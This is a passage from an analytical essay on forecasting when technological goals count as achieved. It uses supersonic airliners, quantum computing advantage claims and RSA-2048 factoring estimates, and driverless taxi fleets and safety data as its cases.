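Range was another constraint. Concorde could cross the Atlantic nonstop, but only with a modest payload. Flights from Paris to Rio had to stop in Dakar, and flights to Caracas stopped in the Azores. A faster aircraft could have saved the most time on the longest journeys, but each stop reduced that saving. The manufacturers designed a version with 500 miles more range but dropped it because of poor sales and rising fuel prices.

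Concorde was also loud near airports and faced noise-related bans. It took off with afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the engine exhaust to add thrust. In early 1969, around the time of the first flight, a panel advising President Richard Nixon called the plane's viability "very much in doubt" because of airport noise, limited range and the cost per seat-mile. *The Supersonic Transport* adds that the administration tried to keep such unfavourable reports confidential, so forecasters outside government had little chance to use them.

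### Cheap seats on wide-body jets

Boeing had expected the 747 to end up hauling freight, but it became the best-selling large jet airliner in history, as FlightGlobal noted in 2001. Its wide cabin, designed for containers, also suited many passengers, and its low running costs per seat let airlines sell cheap tickets. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, US airlines were convinced that existing subsonic jets were more economical than Concorde, so none of them bought one.

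Wide-body jets were a partial substitute for supersonic travel. The journey still took seven or eight hours, but they gave people an affordable way to reach distant places, which turned out to be what most wanted. That left Concorde with travellers who would pay a very high fare to save half a day.

Better subsonic jets also raised the standard that a supersonic one had to meet, so Concorde could have met every number in its designers' plans and still fallen further behind. Kennedy's cost target required the new aircraft to be about as cheap to operate as its subsonic rivals. When he set it, the rival was the Boeing 707, which achieved 33.3 passenger-miles per gallon. On the same rough calculation, Concorde would have matched the 707's operating costs if fuel made up about 31 percent of them. Against the DC-10, a wide-body jet that achieved 53.6 passenger-miles per gallon, the figure falls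 to about 17 percent.

### Whether a lapsed goal has arrived

Supersonic passenger travel arrived in January 1976, if the first scheduled flights are the test. A forecasting question about when an airline would first sell supersonic tickets would have closed that year, and Concorde's later retirement would not have reopened it.

Travellers could not buy a ticket for a supersonic flight in 2010, so anyone who treated the goal as permanently achieved would have been wrong about that year. Resolution criteria therefore need to state whether one occurrence is enough or the service has to remain available.

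Requiring the service to run for ten years would exclude the Tu-144, which carried passengers for about seven months, but Concorde would pass easily. The planners of the 1960s envisioned supersonic flight as the normal choice, so a threshold for their goal has to be based on passenger numbers or price. For example, it might require half of all passengers on journeys over 3,000 miles to fly faster than sound, a share that no year has come close to reaching.

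The lag has now run for nearly 51 years, including about 23 after the lapse, when there was no weak form in service to improve. Those years belong in the total, since anyone who started waiting in 1976 has lived through them. But they are poor evidence of how hard the engineering is, because they mostly reflect a lack of customers. Calling the case censored also suggests that the full goal will eventually be met, though airlines may never want enough supersonic aircraft for that to happen.

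### Supersonic projects in late 2026

Work on the sonic boom has resumed. The US company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft, the XB-1, faster than sound in early 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) reports that the XB-1 achieved "Mach cutoff", so its boom did not reach the ground. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the surface than in the cold air at cruising height, so the shock wave bends upwards as it descends. If the aircraft isn't too fast, the wave turns back up before it reaches the ground.

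The speed limit follows from the speed of sound, which is about 340 metres per second near the ground and 295 at cruising height. In still air the aircraft has to stay below about Mach 1.15 (340 / 295), or some 1,220 kilometres per hour. That is roughly a third faster than an ordinary airliner but far slower than Concorde's 2,150.

NASA is trying to soften the boom instead. The long, thin shape of its X-59 research aircraft is meant to keep the shock waves from merging into a loud bang. The X-59 first broke the sound barrier in June 2026, at Mach 1.1 (Thompson, 2026, *NASA's experimental X-59 jet breaks sound barrier for 1st time*). On 12 June it reached its target of Mach 1.4 at about 55,000 feet, but an F-15 flying alongside masked the sound with its own boom (GeekRadar, 2026, *NASA now owns the X-59*). NASA announced on 23 November that it had taken ownership of the aircraft from its builder,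 Lockheed Martin. It still has to measure what people on the ground hear.

In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the US ban on supersonic flight over land. On 30 June 2026 the agency proposed replacing the ban with a noise standard, which would let sufficiently quiet supersonic aircraft fly over land. The order requires final noise standards by mid-2027 (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*). A new rule could open many routes that Concorde never had, but it would not address fuel use.

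Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at about 1,800 kilometres per hour without afterburners, according to InternetUA's *Надзвукові пасажирські польоти можуть повернутися* (2026). It would be smaller and slower than Concorde, so even if it succeeded, it would at first restore only the weak form. Boom has been developing its own engine since 2022. On 21 November 2026, it first ran a prototype of the engine's core, which compresses air and burns fuel, in a brief test.

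Boom's target for Overture is 2029, but Scott Kirby, who runs United Airlines, one of the first customers, said in October that "it's going to take longer" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). The core of Overture's engine will also power a 42-megawatt turbine that generates electricity for AI data centres, and Boom plans to sell the turbine first. Turbine sales could help pay for the aircraft engine, or the turbine could become the company's main business.

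## Quantum computers that win narrow contests

Quantum computers have so far beaten ordinary computers mainly at tasks that researchers designed for the contest, whereas Concorde sold a service its passengers wanted. More than once, someone later found a way for ordinary computers to catch up.

### Qubits and errors

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can also be in a superposition, a mix of 0 and 1 in set proportions, and reading it gives one or the other at random. Describing n qubits takes up to 2ⁿ numbers, one for each possible string of 0s and 1s, so 53 qubits can take about nine quadrillion. A quantum program, or circuit, is a sequence of operations called gates, which change these numbers so that wrong answers tend to cancel out.

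Errors are the main obstacle. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Hangleiter, 2026) gives an error rate of 0.15 percent per two-qubit gate for a 56-qubit machine from the company Quantinuum. At that rate, a program with 1,000 such gates runs without an error about 22 percent of the time, and one with 10,000 does so about once in three million attempts.

Engineers can't protect a qubit by copying it and taking a majority vote, because nobody can copy a qubit with unknown contents, and reading it ends the superposition. Naru News' *What is a logical qubit?* describes how a group of physical qubits can instead share one qubit's information and work as a single "logical qubit". Extra qubits check whether neighbours still agree without reading that information, and mismatches show where an error has probably happened. Larger groups make fewer errors if the physical qubits are accurate enough.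 Otherwise, the added qubits cause more errors than they remove.

*Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) gives a simplified example of factoring a 2,048-bit number. As a quantity called the code distance rises, the logical error rate falls exponentially, while the number of physical qubits per logical qubit grows only with the square of the distance. The factoring takes 4,096 logical qubits, each made of 27² = 729 physical qubits at a distance of 27, for a total of about three million physical qubits.

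The full goal is a fault-tolerant quantum computer, which corrects its errors well enough to run long, useful programs. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum method for factoring large numbers that would break the widely used RSA encryption. Physicists also want to simulate molecules and materials. In *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond*, Preskill (2018) saw good reason to believe that a quantum computer could efficiently simulate any process in nature. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) report that Shor's method needs billions of logical operations without an error. A machine without error correction can perform thousands of operations before errors spoil the result.

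### Names for smaller goals

With the full goal so far off, physicists named thresholds they might reach sooner. In a 2011 talk, John Preskill of the California Institute of Technology coined "quantum supremacy" for the point at which quantum machines perform tasks beyond ordinary digital computers. The published version, *Quantum computing and the entanglement frontier* (Preskill, 2012), noted that most researchers believed this was possible but that nobody had proved it. Preskill's 2018 paper introduced the term "noisy intermediate-scale quantum" (NISQ) for machines with tens to hundreds of qubits and no full error correction.

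Some researchers preferred "quantum advantage" to "supremacy". *The Road to Quantum Computational Supremacy* (2017) reported that no such alternative had gained ground, but "quantum advantage" has since become the usual term, and its meaning has widened. Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Advantage*, write that the advantage might be in accuracy, efficiency or energy use, and that some people also count a quantum machine working alongside a supercomputer. Under Hangleiter's stricter definition, the machine must run a program for a task specified in advance, its lead must grow with the problem's size, and no classical (ordinary) computer of the time may be able to do the same task.

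### Google's sampling contest of 2019

In 2019 Google claimed to have reached quantum supremacy with Sycamore, a chip with 53 working qubits. Its researchers chose gates at random, ran them in 20 cycles and read out the qubits as a string of 53 bits. They repeated this many times. A random circuit makes some strings more likely than others, and the task is to produce strings with the right frequencies, which are very hard to calculate. Hangleiter, who defends the experiment's importance, calls the task "(nearly) useless".

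Google reported that its Sycamore quantum processor took 200 seconds to complete a task that Google's researchers estimated would take Summit, then the leading supercomputer, about 10,000 years (*Google Quantum AI's Quest for Error-Corrected Quantum Computers*, 2024).

The output was very noisy. Sycamore misread each qubit about 4 percent of the time, so even with perfect gates it would have read all 53 correctly only 11 percent of the time. Researchers score such experiments on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect sampler. Google's machine and similar ones built later in China scored between 0.0005 and 0.002, but they produced so many samples that even these scores are clearly above zero.

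IBM, which builds competing machines, replied that a better classical method would take days. *Superconducting Qubits* (2019) puts Google's lead at three to nine orders of magnitude, depending on the classical algorithm and hardware. At the low end, a classical computer would need a thousand times Google's 200 seconds, or a little over two days.

The lead then disappeared. According to *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023), several groups found classical algorithms ten orders of magnitude faster than those in Google's paper, which at face value cuts 10,000 years to about half a minute. Hangleiter reports that a classical simulation first matched Google's samples after two years, and that such a simulation now takes minutes.

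Noise made Sycamore easier to simulate. A classical program only has to match the quantum machine's score, so it can leave out some of the links between qubits. This lowers its score and reduces the work in proportion, so matching a score of 0.002 takes about a five-hundredth of the work of a perfect simulation.

Sycamore worked as Google described. Other researchers have since calculated the score directly, and it agrees with Google's estimate. The mistake was in the estimate for the classical computer.

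### Why a win can be withdrawn

The lead of a quantum computer at date t is

L(t) = C(t) / Q

A quantum computer wins one of these contests by finishing a task faster than the best known classical method could. The quantum machine's time is fixed once the experiment is over, but the best classical time falls whenever somebody finds a faster method. Fusion ignition is also a threshold well short of practical use, but it is measured against the laser energy of the same shot, which no later discovery can change.

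Whether Google's claim was true in 2019 depends on the wording of the threshold. *The Road to Quantum Computational Supremacy* quotes a definition in which no "known algorithm" on an existing supercomputer can do the task in a reasonable time. Under that definition, methods invented in 2021 don't matter, and the only dispute is whether the days IBM estimated count as a reasonable time. Without the word "known", an algorithm discovered later can disprove the claim if it could have done the task in a reasonable time on a 2019 supercomputer.

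A new classical algorithm can change whether a past quantum result still counts as a win, whereas Concorde's retirement did not undo its earlier flights. A forecasting question on quantum supremacy would probably have resolved as "yes" in 2019, and its author might have regretted that resolution two years later.

Resolution criteria could include a waiting period, such as requiring that a win remain unmatched after three years of attempts. Google's 2019 claim would have failed this test, but a Chinese experiment with 56 qubits would have passed. *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021) reports that the experiment took 1.2 hours and estimates that the best supercomputer would need at least eight years. Hangleiter notes a later estimate of a few days on a machine with thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), but nobody has run the full simulation.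 Later sampling experiments, with up to 98 qubits, are even harder to simulate.

Based on these later experiments, Hangleiter thinks quantum advantage has arrived. When Hangleiter informally polled other quantum researchers, fewer than half agreed. Many seemed to have dismissed the idea after the simulation of Sycamore and not followed the later work.

A better reason for doubt is that the mathematical evidence that the task is hard applies to nearly perfect machines, and the real ones were noisy. Hangleiter considers this probably the strongest objection. He answers that researchers have spent years looking for classical shortcuts and found only ones that reduce the computation in proportion to the score. The results are also hard to check. Calculating the score takes the same kind of computation that is supposed to be impossible, so experimenters extrapolate from smaller or simpler circuits.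 Some fast classical programs can also earn a respectable score without simulating the circuit faithfully. Hangleiter thinks the evidence is comparable to the first tests of quantum entanglement in the 1980s, which convinced most physicists although some loopholes remained.

### Claims from 2024 to 2026

Google announced another sampling win in December 2024 with Willow, a 105-qubit chip, though Willow's error-correction results mattered more for the full goal.

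In March 2025 the Canadian company D-Wave claimed an advantage over classical computers in simulating disordered magnets. Its machine is an annealer, which guides thousands of qubits gradually towards a low-energy state instead of running a sequence of gates. Critics responded the same month with *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (2025). A tensor network is a compressed description of many qubits that works well when the links between them are limited. The critics accurately simulated systems of hundreds of qubits by matching the shape of their network to that of the magnet.

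D-Wave's researchers replied in *Comment on "Dynamics of disordered quantum systems …"* (2025) that the new method was impressive but only narrowed the range of problems on which their machine was ahead. The critics had covered magnets in two and three dimensions, while D-Wave had also simulated more densely connected ones. In August 2026, Hernández reported in *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* that classical computation was more accurate than the annealer for some of these magnets. Rebuttals can be wrong too. *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (2026) credits two other researchers with finding a flaw in an earlier version of its simulations.

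Google made its next claim, Quantum Echoes, in October 2025. The chip runs a circuit forwards, disturbs a qubit and runs the circuit backwards, which shows how the disturbance has spread. In March 2026 Kshetrimayum and colleagues listed Quantum Echoes among the claims that other researchers were still scrutinising.

*IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* (Greene, 2026) reports that IBM and its partners announced three demonstrations on 30 July 2026 and challenged others to prove them wrong. Two of them simulated the physics of materials. IBM (2026) reported that in the one with the company Qedma, which used up to 74 qubits, the leading classical methods failed to give consistent answers. The quantum answer is therefore valuable if it is right, but hard to check.

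The third demonstration was a new kind of sampling contest, with a circuit of 70 qubits in a line and 70 layers of gates. It included checks that detect errors, so the researchers could discard bad runs and put a lower limit on the quality of the rest. The quantum computer produced 2,051 samples in 16.1 minutes.

In *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (August 2026), Manabe, Gu and Pan calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 samples in 37.3 minutes on 256 GPUs. A simulation that follows the qubits through time has to handle up to 2⁷⁰ numbers. Manabe and colleagues instead worked along the line of qubits from one end to the other. The size of the calculation then depends on half the number of layers, and the largest table has 2³⁵ entries. They estimated that producing samples of the same quality as IBM's would take 10.6 minutes, less time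 than the quantum computer needed.

IBM's researchers then joined the ends of the line to form a ring, which removes the shortcut. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised experiment, which used 64 qubits and 73 layers, and now lists the three critics as co-authors. The critics consider the ring infeasible for their own method. Martiel and colleagues expect simulation times to change as methods and hardware improve.

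| Claim | Quantum result | Classical estimate at the time | Later classical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | 53 qubits, 200 seconds | 10,000 years | Minutes |
| Chinese team, 2021 | 56 qubits, 1.2 hours | At least 8 years | Days, by estimate only |
| D-Wave, 2025 | Simulated magnets | Out of reach | More accurate than D-Wave in some cases |
| IBM and Chicago, July 2026 | 70 qubits, 16.1 minutes | Out of reach | 37.3 minutes |
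| IBM and Chicago, revised | 64 qubits, 14.5 minutes | Out of reach | None by the method that beat the first version |

Some newer contests compare quantum computers with a proven limit on classical performance instead of the best known classical method. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that Google's researchers won 98.30 percent of the time at a task with a classical limit of 88.89 percent. In September Quantinuum demonstrated an advantage that grows exponentially in a game whose results are easy to check (Swayne (2026), in *Game On*). No new algorithm can overturn a proven limit. But such limits usually depend on restrictions, such as players who can't communicate, and an ordinary computer free of those restrictions might do as well.

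### Progress on error correction

Willow's logical qubit was a step towards the full machine. Google built it from 101 physical qubits in 2024 and showed that larger groups of qubits made fewer errors than smaller ones, which is necessary for adding more qubits to be useful.

Quantinuum has since gone further with Helios, whose qubits are electrically trapped atoms. Hughes (2026), in *A new record in quantum error correction*, reports a failure rate of 0.0005 percent per round of checks. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*, adds that each increase in the size of the code cut errors about 12-fold on average. Naru News points out that the record came from 73 qubits that stored information but did no calculation.

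Calculations with logical qubits are still small. Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran an algorithm on 12 logical qubits in November 2026, but they had not established fault tolerance for the whole computation, according to Quantum.world. The company Infleqtion reported 30 logical qubits made from only 80 atoms, but its code can detect errors without being able to correct them (Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*). So the number of logical qubits alone is a poor measure of progress.

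Error detection stops helping as programs get longer, because the machine has to discard every run in which it finds an error. In IBM's revised experiment, about one run in 2,600 passed the checks. At the same error rate, a circuit ten times larger would pass in about one run in 10³⁴, which is the original fraction raised to the tenth power. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't scale indefinitely, though they suggest the same codes might support fault tolerance on better hardware.

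Sampling contests contribute less directly to building a fault-tolerant machine. They gave engineers a reason to build larger chips with better gates, which such a machine also needs, but a chip can win a contest without correcting any errors. D-Wave's annealer is further from the full goal because it can't run arbitrary programs, such as Shor's algorithm. It will be a partial substitute if physicists come to rely on it to simulate magnets.

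### The distance to breaking RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is encryption with 2,048-bit keys. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking it would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits and less than a week. Multiplying qubits by days gives 6.7 million for the first design and up to 7 million for the second, so most of the reduction in qubits may have come from allowing more time.

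The newest estimates also reduce the total work. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) describes a design that saves operations by looking up values for several parts of the calculation at once. With the hardware Gidney assumed, the design takes 2.7 days and still fits within a million qubits.

Other designs use far fewer qubits but assume better hardware. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes Pinnacle, which needs fewer than 100,000 qubits, each connected to ten others. Such a machine may be harder to build than a larger but simpler one. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates 67,000 to 102,000 qubits for RSA-2048, far more than its title suggests. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Alice & Bob, need only 22,593 of its "cat qubits",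 but they assume that such a qubit goes about 100 years without flipping between 0 and 1, far longer than anyone has measured. They estimate 45,000 if it flips about once an hour.

| Design | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
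| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | Under 1 million | 2.7 days |

By Hangleiter's account, current processors have at most the low hundreds of qubits of the kind these designs need. The gap in error rates is also large. Sharma and Lau's 2.7-day design uses 1,450 logical qubits and, in each of about nine runs, about 328 million Toffoli gates, an especially costly operation. If each of these gates took only one round of checks, the logical qubits would have about 480 billion chances to fail per run. At Helios's rate of one error in 200,000 chances, each run would have about 2.4 million errors, but nearly all runs need to have none.

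If each step up in code size kept cutting errors 12-fold, six more steps would bring the expected number of errors just below one. The true requirement is stricter because real gates take many rounds. Each step also makes every logical qubit larger, and the machine would need 1,450 of them working together.

Speed may be the last requirement to be met. Ivezic considers it the main constraint on Helios now that the machine's error rate is so low. Sharma and Lau calculate that one of their designs for a neutral-atom computer would take 29 years to break a single key.

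Hangleiter proposes a nearer threshold of 100 logical qubits that can run a million gates, which would take 1,000 to 10,000 physical qubits. That would still be orders of magnitude short of breaking encryption. Hangleiter adds that existing devices are nowhere near useful for chemistry or materials science. Even the full machine would not speed up everything. A proof found with AI in November 2026 established that a quantum computer can get by with reading exponentially less of its input than a classical computer only when the problem has some special structure (Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*).

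The lag since Google's 2019 experiment is now seven years. Better algorithms and designs have since cut the number of qubits needed to factor an RSA-2048 key by a factor of at least 20, so a forecaster who tracked only the hardware would have missed much of the progress. Once somebody does factor such a key, the date will be easy to settle, because anyone can check the result by multiplying the two factors, and no later algorithm can invalidate it.

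## Driverless taxis in limited areas

Driverless taxis have arrived one city at a time, so the date of their arrival, unlike that of breaking an RSA-2048 key, depends on where the passenger lives.

The full goal is a car that drives itself anywhere a person could. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and Fortune (2016) reported that the company scorned a gradual approach and was pushing for fully autonomous vehicles. The project later became Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

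Engineers describe the partial versions with a scale from SAE International, a standards body. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, explains the scale in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A Level 2 car can steer and brake, but a person has to watch the road. A Level 4 car does all the driving without supervision under certain conditions, such as within one part of a city. A Level 5 car would drive itself under all conditions, and none existed in July 2026.

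A Level 4 taxi is therefore a weak form of the goal. Levels 4 and 5 differ in where and when the car can drive itself, not in how well it drives. Within its area, a Level 4 car may drive better than most people and still be unable to leave that area.

### Forecasts for 2020

Chris Urmson, who ran Google's driverless car project, once hoped that the cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled this in a 2019 blog post, when executives were backing away from such predictions. In 2016 Urmson made a forecast without a date, telling Reuters he had gone from hoping that driverless cars would happen to "knowing it will happen".

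According to Brooks, Elon Musk predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have a million cars on the road in 2020 that were so reliable that "no one needs to pay attention". Kai-Fu Lee, who invests in Chinese AI companies, publicly doubted that a million robotaxis would be working by then, and Brooks agreed with him. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's taxis took until about September 2026 to drive their first million miles without a supervisor on board.

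In 2020, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix, but its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a driver that year. A forecaster who had predicted a public driverless taxi by 2020 would have been right, but badly wrong if they had also expected driverless cars to be common by then.

### Fleets in late 2026

According to IIHS, Waymo expanded from Phoenix to San Francisco (2022), Los Angeles (2023) and, on a small scale, Austin (2024). In September 2026 it started taking passengers in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). At first it gradually admitted people from a waiting list. On 14 October it opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

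The table shows Waymo's four oldest service areas. The fleet and area figures are Bloomberg's estimates, cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), and the mileage comes from Waymo.

| Area | Service began | Cars, September 2026 | Service area | Driverless miles to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | Over 500 | Over 900 km² | 92.1 million |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 2022 | Over 1,200 | Over 860 km² | 82.4 million |
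| Los Angeles | 2023 | Over 900 | Over 310 km² | 67.1 million |
| Austin | 2024 (limited) | Over 300 | Over 390 km² | 21.1 million |

Including the newer cities, Bloomberg's estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars and about 3,900 square kilometres, or roughly 0.04 percent of US land, although a far larger share of Americans live there. In one week in late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles (650 square kilometres) in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), which enlarged the total by about a sixth.

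California publishes the best figures on use. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo has at least 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so each car gave at most about 24 rides a day on average. If Waymo's cars elsewhere were equally busy, the whole fleet gave about 2.6 million rides that month.

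Tesla is much further behind than its announcements suggest. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervisors by August 2026. On 2 December the company announced 10 million autonomous miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that this total may include supervised driving, so it isn't comparable with the September figure of one million unsupervised miles.

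Counts of Tesla's cars need similar care. By late November, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, two-seaters without pedals or a steering wheel, in Texas, but riders had spotted only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). In October, Tesla enlarged its Houston service area with just 34 cars to cover it (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*). In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide have also launched driverless taxis in parts of several cities.

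### What still makes the service partial

According to TechSpot, Level 4 cars can drive themselves only in specific, mapped areas. This limit has eased the most. Waymo operated in one city in 2020, four by the end of 2024 and 14 by September 2026. Progress can also go backwards. The General Motors subsidiary Cruise ran driverless cars in San Francisco until October 2023, when it stopped driverless operations everywhere after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

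Weather is another limit. Waymo says the cities in its safety data have no appreciable snowfall, so the data can't show how its cars handle snow. In September 2026 it opened in Denver, its first city where heavy snow is routine, and this winter will be its first there with public passengers.

The cars also rely on remote staff. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) distinguishes remote operation, in which a person controls the vehicle directly, from remote assistance, which Waymo is known to use. US crash records don't separate the two. They list Waymo's driverless cars as having no operator and Cruise's as having a remote one, even though both companies had staff on call. Outsiders therefore can't use these records to tell whether the cars are becoming more independent.

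Cost is harder to judge. The cars carry expensive sensors, and Hubbard reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. If a share e of all miles is empty and each mile costs c, then each passenger mile costs

c / (1 − e)

When half the miles are empty, the fare for each passenger mile has to cover two miles of driving, so removing the driver's wages won't by itself make rides cheap. Ordinary taxis also drive empty between fares, so this doesn't show that Waymo is less efficient. Waymo is also widening its choice of vehicles, and in August 2026 it made its new Ojai van available to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko (2026), in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

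### Crashes compared with human drivers

A driverless car has to be safe as well as able to finish the trip. The best independent evidence on safety is a study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They compared Waymo's driverless cars, which covered about 50 million miles, with human drivers, who covered 222 billion, in the same four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. They left out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in those years.

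The researchers first had to make the crash counts comparable. For most of the period, companies had to report any physical contact to regulators, while people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted 64 of the 372 crashes on public roads involving Waymo's driverless cars by this standard.

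| Area | Waymo crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68 percent lower. Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, where human drivers had the highest crash rate, which could distort the comparison. If human drivers had divided their miles among the four areas as Waymo did, their rate would have been about 3.8, and Waymo's would still have been 67 percent lower. The Austin result is very weak evidence because it is based on two crashes.

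Teoh and colleagues consider the main limitation to be their own judgement about which crashes people would have reported. For Waymo's rate to equal the human one, about 139 of the 308 crashes they excluded, or 45 percent, would have to have been excluded wrongly. This seems unlikely, because across all companies the records mentioned police involvement in only 16 percent of the excluded crashes.

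Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower than that of human drivers, partly because some of its miles were driven with nobody in the car. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. The study covers too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers were involved in one about every 45 million miles, so a fleet no safer than they were would have had only about one over the distance Waymo drove.

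More than four-fifths of Waymo's driverless miles came after the study period. By the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million, and Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its figures work out to about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. This is the company's own analysis, but it publishes the underlying data, and its results agree fairly well with the independent ones. The results show that Waymo drives more safely than people on the city streets it has chosen, but driving on mountain roads in winter is still a separate requirement.

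### How bets on self-driving cars turned out

In 2010 the journalist Timothy Lee bet Ryan Avent $500 on whether Avent's infant daughter would need to learn to drive. Under the terms in *A Bet* (Lee, 2010), on the daughter's 16th birthday, in 2026, someone without a licence would have to be able to get into a self-driving car in Washington, DC, give it an address in Philadelphia, and sleep until it arrived. The car had to be generally available to customers, and nobody could help guide it "either in the car or over the air".

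On these terms, Lee should have won. Waymo's 14 cities in September 2026 did not include Washington or Philadelphia, and even if they had, the ban on remote help might have ruled out a Waymo ride. An early commenter on the post had suggested that the choice of route might decide the bet in Lee's favour.

Lee's wider forecast was less accurate. He doubted that consumers would have access to self-driving cars before the 2030s, but people in Phoenix could hail one ten years earlier. He also expected the policy debate to start in earnest only once prototypes had safety records comparable to those of human drivers. But California was already requiring crash reports from test cars in 2014, and Google won an important ruling from federal regulators in February 2016, four years before its public service began. Some of the legal work overlapped with the engineering, which shortened the wait.

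Polymarket, a prediction market, took bets on when Tesla would launch a robotaxi service. When Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, its investors celebrated, but the market's odds of a launch that month fell. According to Fortune (2025), the terms excluded any programme limited to employees or "invite-only testers", and Tesla had invited its first riders. The terms also excluded cars that deliver themselves from the factory, which Tesla demonstrated the same week. Traders put the chance of a qualifying launch in July at less than one in three. Investors and traders could agree on what had happened in Austin and still disagree on whether the service had launched.

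In a third bet, still open, the programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood have staked $10,000, to go to charity, on whether Level 5 cars will be commercially available for passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. Carmack bet that they will be. The terms, which Atwood published as codinghorror in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, require the car to perform all driving tasks under all conditions, except in natural disasters or emergencies. Carmack could lose even if Waymo opens in every major US city before 2030, because cars that had to stay within mapped areas or stop for snow would not qualify.

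The bet's deadline is only three years away, and Waymo's growth is weak evidence about who will win. Each new city makes Level 4 more useful, but Level 5 also requires the car to drive in places that nobody has prepared for it. A Waymo car driving well in an unmapped town would be stronger evidence.

### A different date for every place

Waymo's service moves closer to the full goal each time it adds a city, because the goal is partly a list of places. By contrast, NIF will still have no turbine after its next laser upgrade, and Concorde never expanded far beyond a few routes. If the car has to drive everywhere, the rule about the latest date applies to the list of places, so the full goal is met when the last one is added.

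Driverless taxis may take a very long time to reach the last places. Companies have good reason to start where many customers live close together and the weather is mild. The last roads will have few passengers and bad conditions, and some may never be worth the cost of mapping. Most Americans could be using driverless taxis every day while the full goal remained unmet, and the change might not have happened on any particular day. Measured from the Phoenix opening in 2020, the lag is now six years, and the case may stay censored long after most people have stopped caring about the difference between widespread service and the full goal.

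A forecaster can get a usable date by asking when driverless taxis could serve a given share of trips, instead of a given share of places. A taxi can serve a trip only if both ends are inside its area. Suppose the area includes a share s of the places in a region. If people chose their starting points and destinations independently, the taxi could serve s² of their trips, so covering half the places would allow only a quarter of the trips. Most real trips are short and tend to stay in one neighbourhood, so the true share is between s² and s.

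By the same reasoning, useful service may grow unevenly. Waymo operates in Austin and San Antonio, but to carry passengers between them it must also serve the 80 miles of road that connect them. Opening that road would add few homes or shops to the service area, yet it would make every trip between the two cities possible at once. A count of cities would not reflect this change, but a question about when driverless taxis could serve half of all US car trips would.

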